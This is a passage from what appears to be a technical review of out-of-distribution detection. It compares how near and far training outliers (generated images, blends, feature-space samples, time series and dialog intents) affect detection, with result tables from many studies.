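A real detector must learn the direction from a limited number of examples, which is hard when the outliers are very close to the data. Suppose the inputs have 100 features, and the detector estimates the direction by subtracting the average of 1,000 in-distribution examples from the average of 1,000 outliers. Random variation in the two averages adds an error of length √(2 × 100/1,000), or about 0.45.

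If the outliers are centred at a distance of 3, this error barely changes the direction. At a distance of 0.1, the estimate is mostly noise and typically points about 77 degrees away from the true direction. The miss rate for OOD inputs centred at a distance of 3 in the true direction is then about 84%, compared with about 9% when the outliers are also centred at 3, even though the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs in both cases.

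Training on outliers that are too far away can also teach a detector features that don't help it reject closer ones. Real images usually change in kind as they get farther from the training data, so a detector can learn to reject static using features that don't help it reject wolves. The Gaussian model leaves out this problem because it keeps the angle fixed.

Mirzaei and colleagues saw signs of this with two detectors, ALOE and ATD, which normally train on TinyImageNet pictures as outliers. When they replaced these pictures with house numbers, handwritten digits or noise, both detectors became noticeably worse at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The replacements are further from CIFAR-10 but also less varied than TinyImageNet, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

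### Stopping an image generator early

A better way to vary distance is to take outliers from one generator at different stages of its training. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Mirzae, Salehi and colleagues, 2022) does this with a diffusion model. The model's pictures gradually become more like those in its training set, so if training stops early, they still differ from the data.

The measure of distance here is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a network's features across two sets of pictures. It is zero if the statistics match. FID describes whole sets, so it can't show whether an individual picture is an outlier.

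They treated one CIFAR-10 class at a time as the in-distribution data. They fine-tuned a large network, already trained on other photographs, to separate that class from the generated pictures. The detector scored each test picture by its distance to the nearest training pictures in the network's feature space. The table shows the AUROC for the other nine CIFAR-10 classes and for the most similar class in CIFAR-100.

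| FID of the outliers | Other CIFAR-10 classes | Most similar CIFAR-100 class |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 91.0 | 65.5 |
| Above 300 | 96.8 | 82.7 |
| 100 to 200 | 97.7 | 87.1 |
| 30 to 50 | 99.1 | 90.0 |
| Below 20 | 92.6 | 68.2 |

This detector worked best with outliers that had an FID between 30 and 50. Moving them closer removed most of the benefit, probably because many of the generated pictures had become ordinary members of the class. Using outliers from much further away reduced performance less, by 2.3 points on the easier test and 7.3 on the harder one.

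The generated pictures also became more varied and realistic as training went on. That may explain part of the improvement between FIDs of 300 and 50. It is less likely to explain the decline at FIDs below 20, where the pictures should have been most realistic.

The best FID also depends on the data. Mirzae and colleagues stop training the generator at an FID of about 40 for small pictures but about 200 for larger ones.

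The quality of the outliers can matter as much as their distance. In a test on photographs of weather conditions, the detector had an AUROC of 86.5% without any outliers. Training on pictures from six other generators lowered this to between 69.6% and 85.3%, while training on pictures from the early-stopped diffusion model raised it to 97.0%. Mirzae and colleagues suggest that the other generators' pictures contained visible artefacts or lacked variety. A network can learn to recognise such artefacts and ignore the features that make a picture unfamiliar.

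A setting that works well for one detector may also fail for another. *RODEO*, which shares some of its authors with the earlier paper, tested the same early-stopped generator with an adversarially trained classifier and a reject class. Against the other CIFAR-10 classes, the AUROC was 29.5%, which is worse than guessing, compared with 99.1% in the earlier paper.

*RODEO* makes its own outliers from training pictures. It adds noise to a picture, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise while steering the result towards a related but different label, such as "nail" or "broken screw" for a picture of a screw. It discards results that still match the original class too well. Detectors trained adversarially with these outliers had a mean AUROC of 85.1% over six datasets, compared with 76.6% for detectors trained the same way with ImageNet pictures and 54.8% for those trained with Gaussian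 noise. When an attacker could alter the test pictures, the figures were 65.6%, 36.5% and 7.1%.

Mirzaei and colleagues attribute this to outliers that are both close and varied, and they combine FID with measures of variety into a single score that is higher for closer, more varied outliers. On CIFAR-10, blends of ImageNet pictures with training pictures scored slightly higher than ImageNet pictures alone (3.34 against 3.21). Yet using the blends as outliers gave an AUROC of 59.4%, compared with 87.3% for ImageNet pictures alone.

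### Generated near outliers against natural pictures

Mukhoti and colleagues, who define near and far OOD by both appearance and meaning, also generated near outliers and compared them with two natural datasets. Their GAN produced images that looked similar to the training data but increased disagreement among several trained classifiers. They kept only images for which the disagreement fell within a set range, because images below it might be in-distribution and images above it were too different to count as near. The remaining images often showed parts of familiar objects oddly arranged.

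Mukhoti and colleagues used outlier exposure with each set of outliers in turn, with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data. The table shows the AUROC for ResNet-50, then for Wide-ResNet.

| Training outliers | Tested on SVHN | Tested on TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 / 81.5 | 79.5 / 81.8 |
| SVHN | (seen in training) | 80.0 / 82.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.0 / 84.5 | 83.1 / 83.0 |
| Generated near outliers | 87.0 / 87.2 | 84.4 / 85.6 |

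The generated outliers did best in every comparison, including on SVHN's house numbers, which look unlike CIFAR-100 pictures. This is evidence that a model trained to reject near outliers can also reject more distant inputs. But on TinyImageNet, the generated outliers improved results by only about four or five points over using no outliers, so many OOD inputs still scored as more familiar than in-distribution ones.

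SVHN is also much less varied than CIFAR-10, so it is hard to attribute the ordering to distance alone. Mukhoti and colleagues measured FID for CIFAR-10 rather than CIFAR-100, and found that the generated pictures were slightly closer to CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-100 was, and much closer than SVHN. The small difference in FID between the generated pictures and the best natural ones may not have caused the difference in AUROC.

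Outliers near the training data did not clearly reduce classification accuracy more than distant ones did. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.5% without outliers to 78.8% with either the generated outliers or SVHN.

### Distance in feature space

Some generators place outliers in a network's feature space, where they can control the distance more precisely. *VOS* (2022) fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and draws samples from it, keeping only those whose density is below a small value ε. Lowering ε moves the outliers farther from the class mean. With a single feature following N(0,1), an ε of 0.0044 keeps only samples more than three standard deviations from the mean, or about one draw in 370.

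The outliers' distance therefore depends on how well the Gaussian fits. If a class has two separate clusters of features, the empty space between them may have a high density under the fitted Gaussian, and *VOS* would place few outliers there. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS, 2023) therefore measures distance without assuming a shape for the feature distribution. It finds the training features furthest from their k-th nearest neighbours, because those features are probably close to the edge. It then draws candidates from a small Gaussian around each of these features and keeps the candidate furthest from the training data. The spread of that Gaussian and the choice of the furthest candidate both move the outliers outward.

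*BOOD* measures distance by how many steps it takes to change the classifier's prediction. At each step, it updates a feature vector z by

z ← z + α · sign(∇ℓ)

where ∇ℓ is the direction in which the classification loss rises fastest, and α is 0.015. Every feature therefore changes by 0.015 in whichever direction makes the current class less likely. The method selects the training features that need the fewest steps to cross into another class, pushes them across and continues for c more steps. A diffusion model then turns the results into pictures.

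In tests with c from 0 to 5 steps, c = 2 worked best. With fewer steps, the features may still be too close to the class they came from, and with more they may end up well inside the neighbouring class, so adding steps doesn't always take them further from the in-distribution data as a whole.

A further test on CIFAR-100 includes outliers that lie within the training data. The table gives averages over five OOD test sets.

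| Features turned into outlier pictures | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Features near the boundary, left where they were | 99.6 | 7.8 |
| Random features, pushed across | 44.3 | 89.8 |
| Features near the boundary, pushed across | 10.7 | 97.4 |

Training on the unmoved features was far worse than guessing. Some contamination would not necessarily do this. If a share p of the outliers are really in-distribution, and q is the density of the rest, the ideal score becomes

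(1 − p) · q(x)/p_in(x) + p

This score ranks inputs in the same order for any p below 1, although a limited training set makes the order harder to learn. At p = 1 the score is constant, so the detector has nothing useful to learn and may instead learn accidental differences, such as those between photographs and pictures from a diffusion model. If real OOD photographs lack these differences, it will classify them as in-distribution.

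In the two rows with pushed features, both sets cross the boundary. The random ones usually start further from it and need more steps, which may distort them more. So the distance past the boundary doesn't fully determine how useful an outlier is.

The *BOOD* paper compares its method with the other generators under the same conditions. DreamOOD, an earlier method, also makes images with a diffusion model but starts from unlikely features rather than features near a decision boundary. The table shows average FPR95 for CIFAR-100 and for 100 ImageNet classes.

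| Method | CIFAR-100 | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, no outliers | 80.2 | 48.1 |
| *VOS* | 74.0 | 49.0 |
| NPOS | 46.7 | 44.0 |
| DreamOOD | 40.3 | 38.8 |
| *BOOD* | 10.7 | 35.4 |

VOS and NPOS generate only features, whereas DreamOOD and BOOD use a diffusion model already trained on a vast number of other images, which may partly explain their advantage. Comparing DreamOOD with BOOD is the fairest test of where to place outliers, and BOOD's large advantage on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 3.4 points on ImageNet. With ImageNet classes as the in-distribution data, BOOD missed 51.9% of texture close-ups, while NPOS missed only 9.0%.

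Other work questions whether all the outliers should be close to the data. *MultiOOD* (2024), which deals with inputs that combine several kinds of data, such as video, criticises earlier generators for neglecting the wider feature space. Its method blends features from neighbouring classes to produce outliers over a larger area. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) measures distance by the k-th nearest neighbour, like NPOS, but generates outliers at many distances. It moves through the feature space in a chain of steps, whose size affects how far the outliers spread.

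### Blending outliers with the training data

Blending offers a simple way to cover a range of distances. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, introduced MixOE, whose blends of a training picture and a real outlier take the form

x̃ = λx_in + (1 − λ)x_out

The training target uses the same proportions as the blend. If λ is the training picture's share of the blend and K is the number of classes, the classifier should give the correct class a probability of λ + (1 − λ)/K and divide the rest equally among the other classes. With 150 classes, the target confidence is about 90% for a blend that is 90% training picture and about 50% for an equal blend. Another version pastes part of one picture into the other instead of averaging the pixels.

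Ordinary outlier exposure trains the classifier to give all classes equal probability on every outlier, however close it is to the training data. If a picture barely differs from the training data, that target conflicts with the classification loss. A target that changes gradually with distance avoids this conflict by letting the classifier stay fairly confident about such pictures.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on datasets of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. They defined nearness by meaning. Near OOD inputs came from held-out classes of the same dataset, and far OOD inputs came from the other three datasets. For real outliers, they used web photographs after removing any related to the four subjects. The table shows FPR95, calculated from their true negative rates and averaged over three splits of the classes. The MixOE results are for the pasting version.

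| In-distribution | Far: confidence | Far: outlier exposure | Far: MixOE | Near: confidence | Near: outlier exposure | Near: MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 28.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 70.5 |
| Cars | 12.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 47.5 | 31.1 |
| Butterflies | 11.5 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 59.8 |
| Birds | 31.3 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 73.3 |

Ordinary outlier exposure worked well on far inputs but made detection of near ones slightly worse on all four datasets. Zhang and colleagues plotted the features to see why. The web photographs surrounded the region where the far inputs lay, but many near inputs were closer to the training data, and some lay inside its clusters. The fourth premise of the original argument therefore did not hold.

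MixOE reduced the misses on near inputs, most clearly for cars, but it still missed nearly three quarters of the unfamiliar birds. It also missed 8.1% of far inputs, compared with 2.0% for outlier exposure. Moving outliers closer to the training data can therefore make detection of far inputs worse. However, MixOE also trained on only half as many web photographs as ordinary outlier exposure, which may have contributed to the increase.

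Chen and colleagues' method selects the hardest outliers for training. In tests on aircraft, cars and birds, a classifier trained this way missed more out-of-distribution inputs close to the training data than one trained without outliers. Even the hardest photographs in a pool of outliers can be much further from the training data than an unfamiliar species of bird is.

MixOE also improved classification accuracy, by 1.1 points on average for the pasting version, while outlier exposure reduced it by 0.3 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the blends closest to the training data act as extra training examples. The targets seem to matter, because accuracy fell by up to 10% when they blended only training pictures with each other and added ordinary outlier exposure separately. Pictures with similar features could then have very different targets, which made learning difficult.

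*Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* varies how the blends are distributed. Each λ comes from a Beta distribution with a parameter α (unrelated to *BOOD*'s step size). At α = 1, every value of λ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Smaller values of α produce mostly near-pure pictures of one kind or the other, and larger values produce mostly even blends. The average λ is always one half, so α changes the spread of distances more than the average distance. These are the results for ordinary MixOE:

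| α | Birds: FPR95 | Birds: accuracy | Aircraft: FPR95 | Aircraft: accuracy | Butterflies: FPR95 | Butterflies: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 81.1 | 5.2 | 80.4 | 2.3 | 87.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 83.9 | 1.0 | 87.3 | 1.3 | 88.0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 84.9 | 1.2 | 88.7 | 1.4 | 88.5 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 85.6 | 1.6 | 89.1 | 3.0 | 88.7 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 85.4 | 3.0 | 88.7 | 3.3 | 89.5 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 84.9 | 3.3 | 88.2 | 4.3 | 89.1 |

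Detection was best on all three datasets at α = 0.3, a setting that makes most blends close to one of the two original pictures but puts some in between. Accuracy was highest at α = 3 or 5, so a developer has to choose between the best detection and the highest accuracy.

The 2025 paper's error rates are hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues. It also describes its OOD inputs as classes left out of the same dataset, but its FPR95 for birds at α = 1 is 3.5%, whereas MixOE missed more than 70% of OOD inputs in their tests. The test inputs or procedure probably differed, so only comparisons within the 2025 paper are reliable.

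The paper's own method blends the logits of the two pictures. With an extra loss that keeps these blended logits close to the logits of the blended picture, α had the opposite effect on birds. Raising α from 0.1 to 10 lowered FPR95 from 1.4% to 0.3%, but accuracy fell from 84.6% to 79.6%. The paper attributes such drops in accuracy to the extra loss, which shrinks the logits of OOD inputs towards zero but also blurs the differences between the known classes.

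## Experiments that train on one kind of outlier and test on another

If rejection spreads outward, a detector trained on near outliers should also reject far inputs of kinds absent from its training. A detector trained on far outliers should be worse at rejecting near inputs, because those would lie in the gap between the in-distribution data and the training outliers. Researchers can check both predictions by training a detector on one group of outliers and testing it on the other.

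### What a fair test needs

The training outliers and the OOD test inputs must come from different sources. Suppose a detector learns to recognise one dataset of outliers perfectly but misses half of all other OOD inputs. If that dataset supplies half of the OOD test inputs, the detector's FPR95 is 25%, although it would be 50% on unfamiliar inputs alone.

Overlap can also come from a network's earlier training. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks on ImageNet-OOD, a test set taken from the larger collection ImageNet-21K. Some had trained on ImageNet-21K before learning the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. AUROC rose sharply among these networks, although their accuracy on the known classes barely varied.

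Researchers must also choose their settings without looking at the test OOD inputs. Lee and colleagues broke this rule by tuning their method on 1,000 images from each test set. Researchers can instead make validation outliers from training images, for example by inverting the colours, averaging two images, or cutting an image into 16 patches and shuffling them.

The comparison also needs the same detector trained without outliers. Many inputs far from the training data are easy to reject, so a low error rate on them doesn't show that training on outliers helped.

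### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich followed these rules fairly closely in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). They chose the weight of the outlier loss using corrupted training images and uniform noise, and used the same weight for every test set. The loss differs from Lee and colleagues' confidence loss only by a constant, so the main change was in the outliers used.

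For classifiers of small pictures, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, with any CIFAR pictures removed. For TinyImageNet and Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, the outliers came from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, with the 1,000 standard classes removed. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich fine-tuned ordinary trained classifiers for five or ten passes over the training data, then tested each one on eight or nine OOD sets, including noise, computer-drawn blobs, textures and photographs. The table shows the averages.

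| In-distribution data | AUROC, no outliers | AUROC, outlier exposure | False alarms, no outliers | False alarms, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 | 34.9 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 | 62.7 | 38.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 | 66.3 | 14.0 |
| Places365 | 66.5 | 90.6 | 63.5 | 28.2 |

The false-alarm columns show the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. The 2018 paper calls this FPR95, but the FPR95 defined earlier swaps the roles of in-distribution and OOD inputs. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

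Outlier exposure improved every average, and it can help with outliers unlike those used in training. The SVHN classifier trained on web photographs as outliers, yet its false alarm rate fell from 11.4% to 0.3% on icons and emojis, and from 6.4% to 0.1% on photographed letters. But the training outliers came from a broad pool, so these results don't show how well boundary outliers would work alone.

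The averages also give a lot of weight to easy inputs. Three of the eight test sets for CIFAR-100 were noise or blobs. On the other five, AUROC rose from 73.1% to 83.5%, a gain of about 10 points, compared with 15 across all eight. On CIFAR-10 pictures, which resemble CIFAR-100 most closely, it rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. Some of these pictures are hard to call outliers, since CIFAR-10 includes trucks and CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks.

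Noise was sometimes hard to detect too. After outlier exposure, the TinyImageNet classifier had an AUROC of only 76.5% on Gaussian noise, compared with 98.5% on textures. Much of this failure came from using confidence as the detection score. Confidence depends only on the probability of the most probable class, but the outlier loss trains the probabilities of all the classes. When Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used a score that takes them all into account, the AUROC on noise rose to 97.1% without further training.

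The method also worked with PixelCNN++, a different kind of model that estimates how probable a picture is under the training distribution. After training on CIFAR-10, PixelCNN++ assigned higher probabilities to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures. Exposure to outliers raised its AUROC on house numbers from 15.8% to 75.8%. On CIFAR-100, the test set closest to CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 52.4% to 68.5%.

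### Which outliers helped in 2018

The 2018 experiments included a fairer test of Lee and colleagues' generator, which is meant to make pictures at the edge of the training data. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich ran its published code with the default settings and used one network for all the test sets. They then fine-tuned that network with web photographs as outliers.

| In-distribution data | AUROC, no outliers | AUROC, generated outliers | AUROC, generated outliers, then web photographs |
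|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.1 | 89.6 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.2 | 69.3 | 77.9 |

The generated outliers raised AUROC by about two points at most, and for CIFAR-10 they raised the false alarm rate from 32.3% to 37.3%. This suggests that Lee and colleagues' larger gains depended partly on tuning for each test set, though it doesn't rule out that better boundary outliers could help more.

Adding noise to training pictures was no better. The classifier quickly learned to recognise the noise and didn't improve on new OOD inputs. The noisy pictures can be very close to the data in pixel distance, so this is a direct example of near outliers failing to help with other inputs.

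Near outliers with new content did better, at least for CIFAR-10. Without outliers, the CIFAR-10 classifier's average AUPR was 59.2%. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is higher for detectors whose alarms are mostly correct, and random guessing would have scored about 17% in these tests. Using pictures from ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers raised the average to 78.5%. With 30 classes it was 85.1%, with 50 classes 85.3%, and with web photographs 90.5%. The results for CIFAR-100 outliers may be slightly inflated if the average includes CIFAR-100, which is one of the eight usual test sets.

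A moderately varied set of near outliers achieved most of the improvement that the huge pool did. Variety mattered more than the number of pictures, since 50,000 web photographs worked almost as well as the full pool. With the datasets swapped, CIFAR-10 pictures hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich attribute to the lack of variety in CIFAR-10.

They also tried giving more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the classifier. This improved detection of the hardest test inputs but slightly worsened detection of noise. The effect was small, but it goes against the idea that a classifier that learns to reject the hardest outliers will automatically reject the rest.

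### Apple leaves, cars and flowers

In May 2026, Shah's *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* tested several methods on a more practical task, detecting disease on apple leaves. The in-distribution data were 15,675 photographs in five classes, one healthy and four diseased. The outliers were 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, a collection of unfamiliar objects that ImageNet classifiers tend to label with high confidence. Those classifiers find it hard to detect them as outliers, but most of the pictures are nothing like apple leaves.

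The test inputs were cars, flowers and close-ups of textures, with flowers intended as the near set. All the classifiers used a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet. Energy fine-tuning, one of the methods in the table, trains the classifier to put the energy scores of leaves and outliers on opposite sides of a margin.

| Method | Outliers in training | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers |
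|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | no | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | no | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Outlier exposure | yes | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | yes | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Reject class | yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

The reject-class method, trained on only 1,600 unrelated pictures as outliers, rejected flowers almost perfectly. Shah treats this as an approximate upper bound because the method requires labelled outliers during training. But outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same pictures, also labelled as outliers, so they had the same information.

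The models also differed in other ways, though. The reject-class model started from the ImageNet weights, while the other two started from the finished leaf classifier and used a lower learning rate. It also had separate yes-or-no outputs, which alone raised the AUROC on flowers from 41.5% to 79.4%, without any outliers in training. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the extra class itself contributed.

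The 41.5% is uncertain, because Shah also reports 58% for the same test. Either way, the ordinary classifier's confidence was of little use on flowers. A score based on the distance between its features and the training features did better, with an AUROC of 81%. Outlier exposure, with confidence as the score, was only slightly better than that, at 82.6%. A developer could have got most of the improvement over the ordinary classifier's confidence by changing the score instead of adding outliers.

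Cars were about as hard to reject as flowers for most methods, even though people would consider flowers much closer to leaves. Shah notes that what looks near to a person may not be near in the network's features. The test didn't include leaves of other crops or apple leaves with unfamiliar diseases, which would have been nearer than flowers and seem quite likely to turn up in an orchard.

Li and colleagues got a much worse result with a reject class. They trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as outliers, then tested it on the other 96 classes. It rejected bottles and cans well, since they resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Two kinds of outlier leave most of the edge uncovered, whereas ImageNet-O is varied. Photographs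 of apple leaves also have a lot in common, so other pictures stand out from them.

### Swapping near and far outliers

In *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) trained on near outliers and tested on far ones, then did the reverse under the same conditions, which none of the experiments above did. The paper uses time series, which are sequences of measurements such as heart recordings or hand movements.

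The experiments used 158 datasets from two public archives, UCR for single-channel time series and UEA for multichannel ones. Each dataset in turn served as the in-distribution data, and the others supplied the OOD inputs. Inputs counted as near if they came from a dataset of the same kind of signal, and as far otherwise. For a classifier trained on heart recordings, for example, another set of heart recordings was near and a set of sound recordings was far.

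Lunardi and colleagues trained on far outliers when the test inputs were near, and vice versa, to prevent the detector from memorising the datasets used to test it. They say that outlier exposure in its original form allowed training and test outliers to overlap, but the 2018 paper required the two groups to be disjoint.

HyperTF makes two slightly altered copies of each outlier. It trains the network to give both copies similar features, different from those of in-distribution series and other outliers, rather than training the classifier to be unsure about outliers. It scores inputs by Mahalanobis distance after scaling all feature vectors to length one.

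The table combines their results with other experiments that roughly test one direction or the other. Lower FPR95 and higher AUROC are better. The row for Zhang and colleagues shows the average over their four datasets, and the row for Mukhoti and colleagues shows results for ResNet-50. The pools used for CIFAR and Places365 were broad and probably included some near outliers.

| Training outliers → test inputs | Study | In-distribution data | Test inputs | Measure | Without → with outliers |
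|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far → near | Lunardi and colleagues | Single-channel series | Same kind of signal | FPR95 | 12.91 → 12.56 |
| Far → near | Lunardi and colleagues | Multichannel series | Same kind of signal | FPR95 | 6.05 → 4.94 |
| Far → near | Zhang and colleagues | Aircraft, cars, butterflies, birds | Held-out classes | FPR95 | 66.8 → 68.8 |
| Far → near | Shah, outlier exposure | Apple leaves | Flowers | AUROC | 41.5 → 82.6 |
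| Broad → near | *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 87.9 → 93.3 |
| Broad → near | *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 75.4 → 75.7 |
| Broad → near | *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* | Places365 | 69 other kinds of scene | AUROC | 61.5 → 63.1 |
| Near → far | Lunardi and colleagues | Single-channel series | Other kinds of signal | FPR95 | 2.12 → 1.90 |
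| Near → far | Lunardi and colleagues | Multichannel series | Other kinds of signal | FPR95 | 3.30 → 4.21 |
| Near → far | Yao and colleagues | 200 ImageNet classes | Far sets | FPR95 | 54.5 → 55.0 |
| Near → far | Mukhoti and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | AUROC | 81.0 → 87.0 |

Neither direction is reliably better, whereas under the claim the near-to-far rows should show clear improvements and the other rows weaker ones. In the time-series experiments, training on far outliers improved detection of near inputs in both archives, while training on near outliers improved detection of far inputs in only one. A nearest-neighbour score gave the same pattern. Training on near outliers lowered its FPR95 on far inputs from 6.0% to 4.5% for single-channel series but raised it from 6.0% to 7.4% for multichannel series.

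In the multichannel failure, the near outliers made the detector worse on only a minority of far inputs. FPR95 fell slightly for each of the five largest kinds of signal, including heart recordings and sound, but rose from 1.3% to 5.6% for the remaining kinds, which Lunardi and colleagues group together.

Poor coverage is a plausible explanation for this failure. The near pool was smaller and less varied than the far one because only a few datasets share a kind of signal with the in-distribution data. When Lunardi and colleagues used the blending method MixOE to add variety, FPR95 on far multichannel inputs fell from 4.21% to 3.03%, slightly better than with no outliers. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of coverage from that of distance, because the two changed together.

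HyperTF also had little room to improve on far inputs, since it missed only 2% to 3% of them when trained without outliers. This was partly because its score measures distance directly. The result is good evidence that a detector can reject most far inputs, but not that it learns to do so from boundary outliers.

Some of the near inputs may not have been outliers. The single-channel archive includes two datasets, Worms and WormsTwoClass, that contain the same number of series of the same length and seem to differ only in their labels. If one serves as the in-distribution data and the other as near OOD, no detector can tell them apart. Pairs like this would raise the error rate on near inputs regardless of which outliers were used in training, and would also put in-distribution data among the near outliers used in training.

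In the same benchmark, ordinary outlier exposure did worse than an ordinary classifier that was also scored by its confidence. After training on far outliers, outlier exposure missed 72.6% of near inputs in the single-channel archive and 76.1% in the multichannel one, while the classifier missed 67.0% and 62.5%. So the benefit of far outliers in the first two rows of the table depends on how the detector uses them.

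### Learning the difference between datasets

Some detectors may learn accidental differences between datasets, like the blur in the earlier example, instead of learning to recognize unfamiliar content. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich saw signs of this in both text and noisy pictures. Detection improved a lot when they processed the outlier text to look more like the training text, and they suggest that the network relies on easy cues without this step.

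One of their image tests partly controls for such cues. TinyImageNet images are cropped closely around an object, so a detector might learn to reject images with a looser crop. To test on 800 other ImageNet classes, they cropped those images the same way where they could. AUROC still rose from 72.8% to 97.9%, so the detector probably wasn't relying on the crop alone.

The time-series benchmark has a similar weakness. To fit every dataset to the same network, Lunardi and colleagues stretched or compressed each OOD series to the length of the in-distribution ones. If a series had too few channels, they duplicated some. A detector could therefore learn to reject series with identical channels, which few real in-distribution recordings would have. That cue would help it detect both near and far inputs in the benchmark, but not an unfamiliar signal from the same sensor.

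Even a genuine difference in content between training data and one group of OOD inputs may not help detect other OOD inputs. Li and colleagues showed this without training on outliers. From the features of a network trained on ImageNet, they kept only the 32 directions that mattered most for ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD pictures combined. This improved the Mahalanobis detector on ImageNet-OOD but made it clearly worse on textures and on the nature photographs of iNaturalist. Which features are useful depends on the OOD inputs, and a detector trained on one group can only learn which features are useful for that group.

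They suggest a similar reason why outlier exposure didn't help their CIFAR-10 classifier reject MNIST digits. The training outliers, from a set called TIN-597, were photographs, and features that separate one group of photographs from another may not help reject digits.

Li and colleagues also tested the classifier on familiar classes with a changed appearance. They used photographs from two other collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10, as well as CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of damage, including blur, fog and snow. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these pictures by more than 10%. They attribute this to training the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large and varied set of pictures. The classifier may also have learned to treat an unusual appearance as a sign of an outlier, even in pictures of classes it was trained on.

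This harm can easily go unnoticed in tests on ordinary in-distribution pictures. In the 2018 experiments, fine-tuning with outliers raised the CIFAR-10 error rate only from 5.16% to 5.27%, and Shah's leaf classifier became very slightly more accurate. A developer who checked only those figures would conclude that the outliers had done no harm, although the classifier might now do worse on a familiar leaf photographed in fog.

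## Out-of-domain text and monitors for language models

Most of the experiments so far used images, but the same question arises for software that takes requests in ordinary language. A banking assistant may use a classifier to assign each message to one of a few dozen kinds of request, called intents, such as checking a balance or reporting a lost card. A message that fits none of them is out-of-domain, the usual term for OOD in work on text. If the classifier assigns it to an intent anyway, the assistant may carry out a command the user never gave.

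A request for a poem about the sea is easy to reject because it has little in common with any supported request. A question about a mortgage is harder to reject if the bank offers only car loans, since questions about both mention interest rates and monthly payments. In *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems*, Zheng, Chen and Huang (2019) give the example of a user who says "Turn on the Bluetooth please" to a phone without Bluetooth. Many supported requests begin with "Turn on" and end with "please", so the classifier may accept this one with high confidence. They observe that most out-of-domain requests resemble supported ones like this because users don't know exactly what an assistant can do.

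### Generating requests close to the supported ones

Zheng and colleagues adapted Lee and colleagues' idea of generating boundary outliers with a GAN. Text makes this harder, because a pixel can become slightly brighter but a word can't become slightly different. They therefore generate lists of numbers and turn these into sentences:

1. An autoencoder learns to turn each supported request into a list of numbers, called a latent code, and back into a request.
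2. A GAN learns to produce artificial codes that resemble the real ones, and the autoencoder turns them into sentences.
3. As in Lee and colleagues' method, the generator also learns to produce outputs for which a classifier gives every class, here every intent, nearly the same probability.

The generated sentences recombine pieces of real requests. Two examples are "Please obtain French" and "How can make my phone get".

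The intent classifier then trains on both supported requests and generated sentences. For the generated sentences, the loss falls as the entropy of the classifier's prediction rises, so, like the confidence loss, it is lowest when every intent has the same probability.

The tests used three kinds of out-of-domain request. The first came from OSQ, an English dataset with 150 supported intents and a set of requests outside them, such as "When was Toyota created". The other two came from Chinese requests to Bixby, Samsung's assistant. Zheng and colleagues held out 310 of the 1,310 intents in this data as near OOD requests, and collected chitchat and nonsense from user logs as far OOD requests. The table shows FPR95.

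| Outliers used in training | OSQ | Bixby, held-out intents | Bixby, chitchat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 77.8 | 52.3 |
| Supported requests with random words replaced | 34.0 | 77.9 | 19.2 |
| Unlabelled requests | 33.2 | 96.4 | 38.4 |
| Generated requests | 25.0 | 76.2 | 7.7 |
| Generated requests, generator also trained on unlabelled ones | 23.7 | 71.7 | 7.6 |

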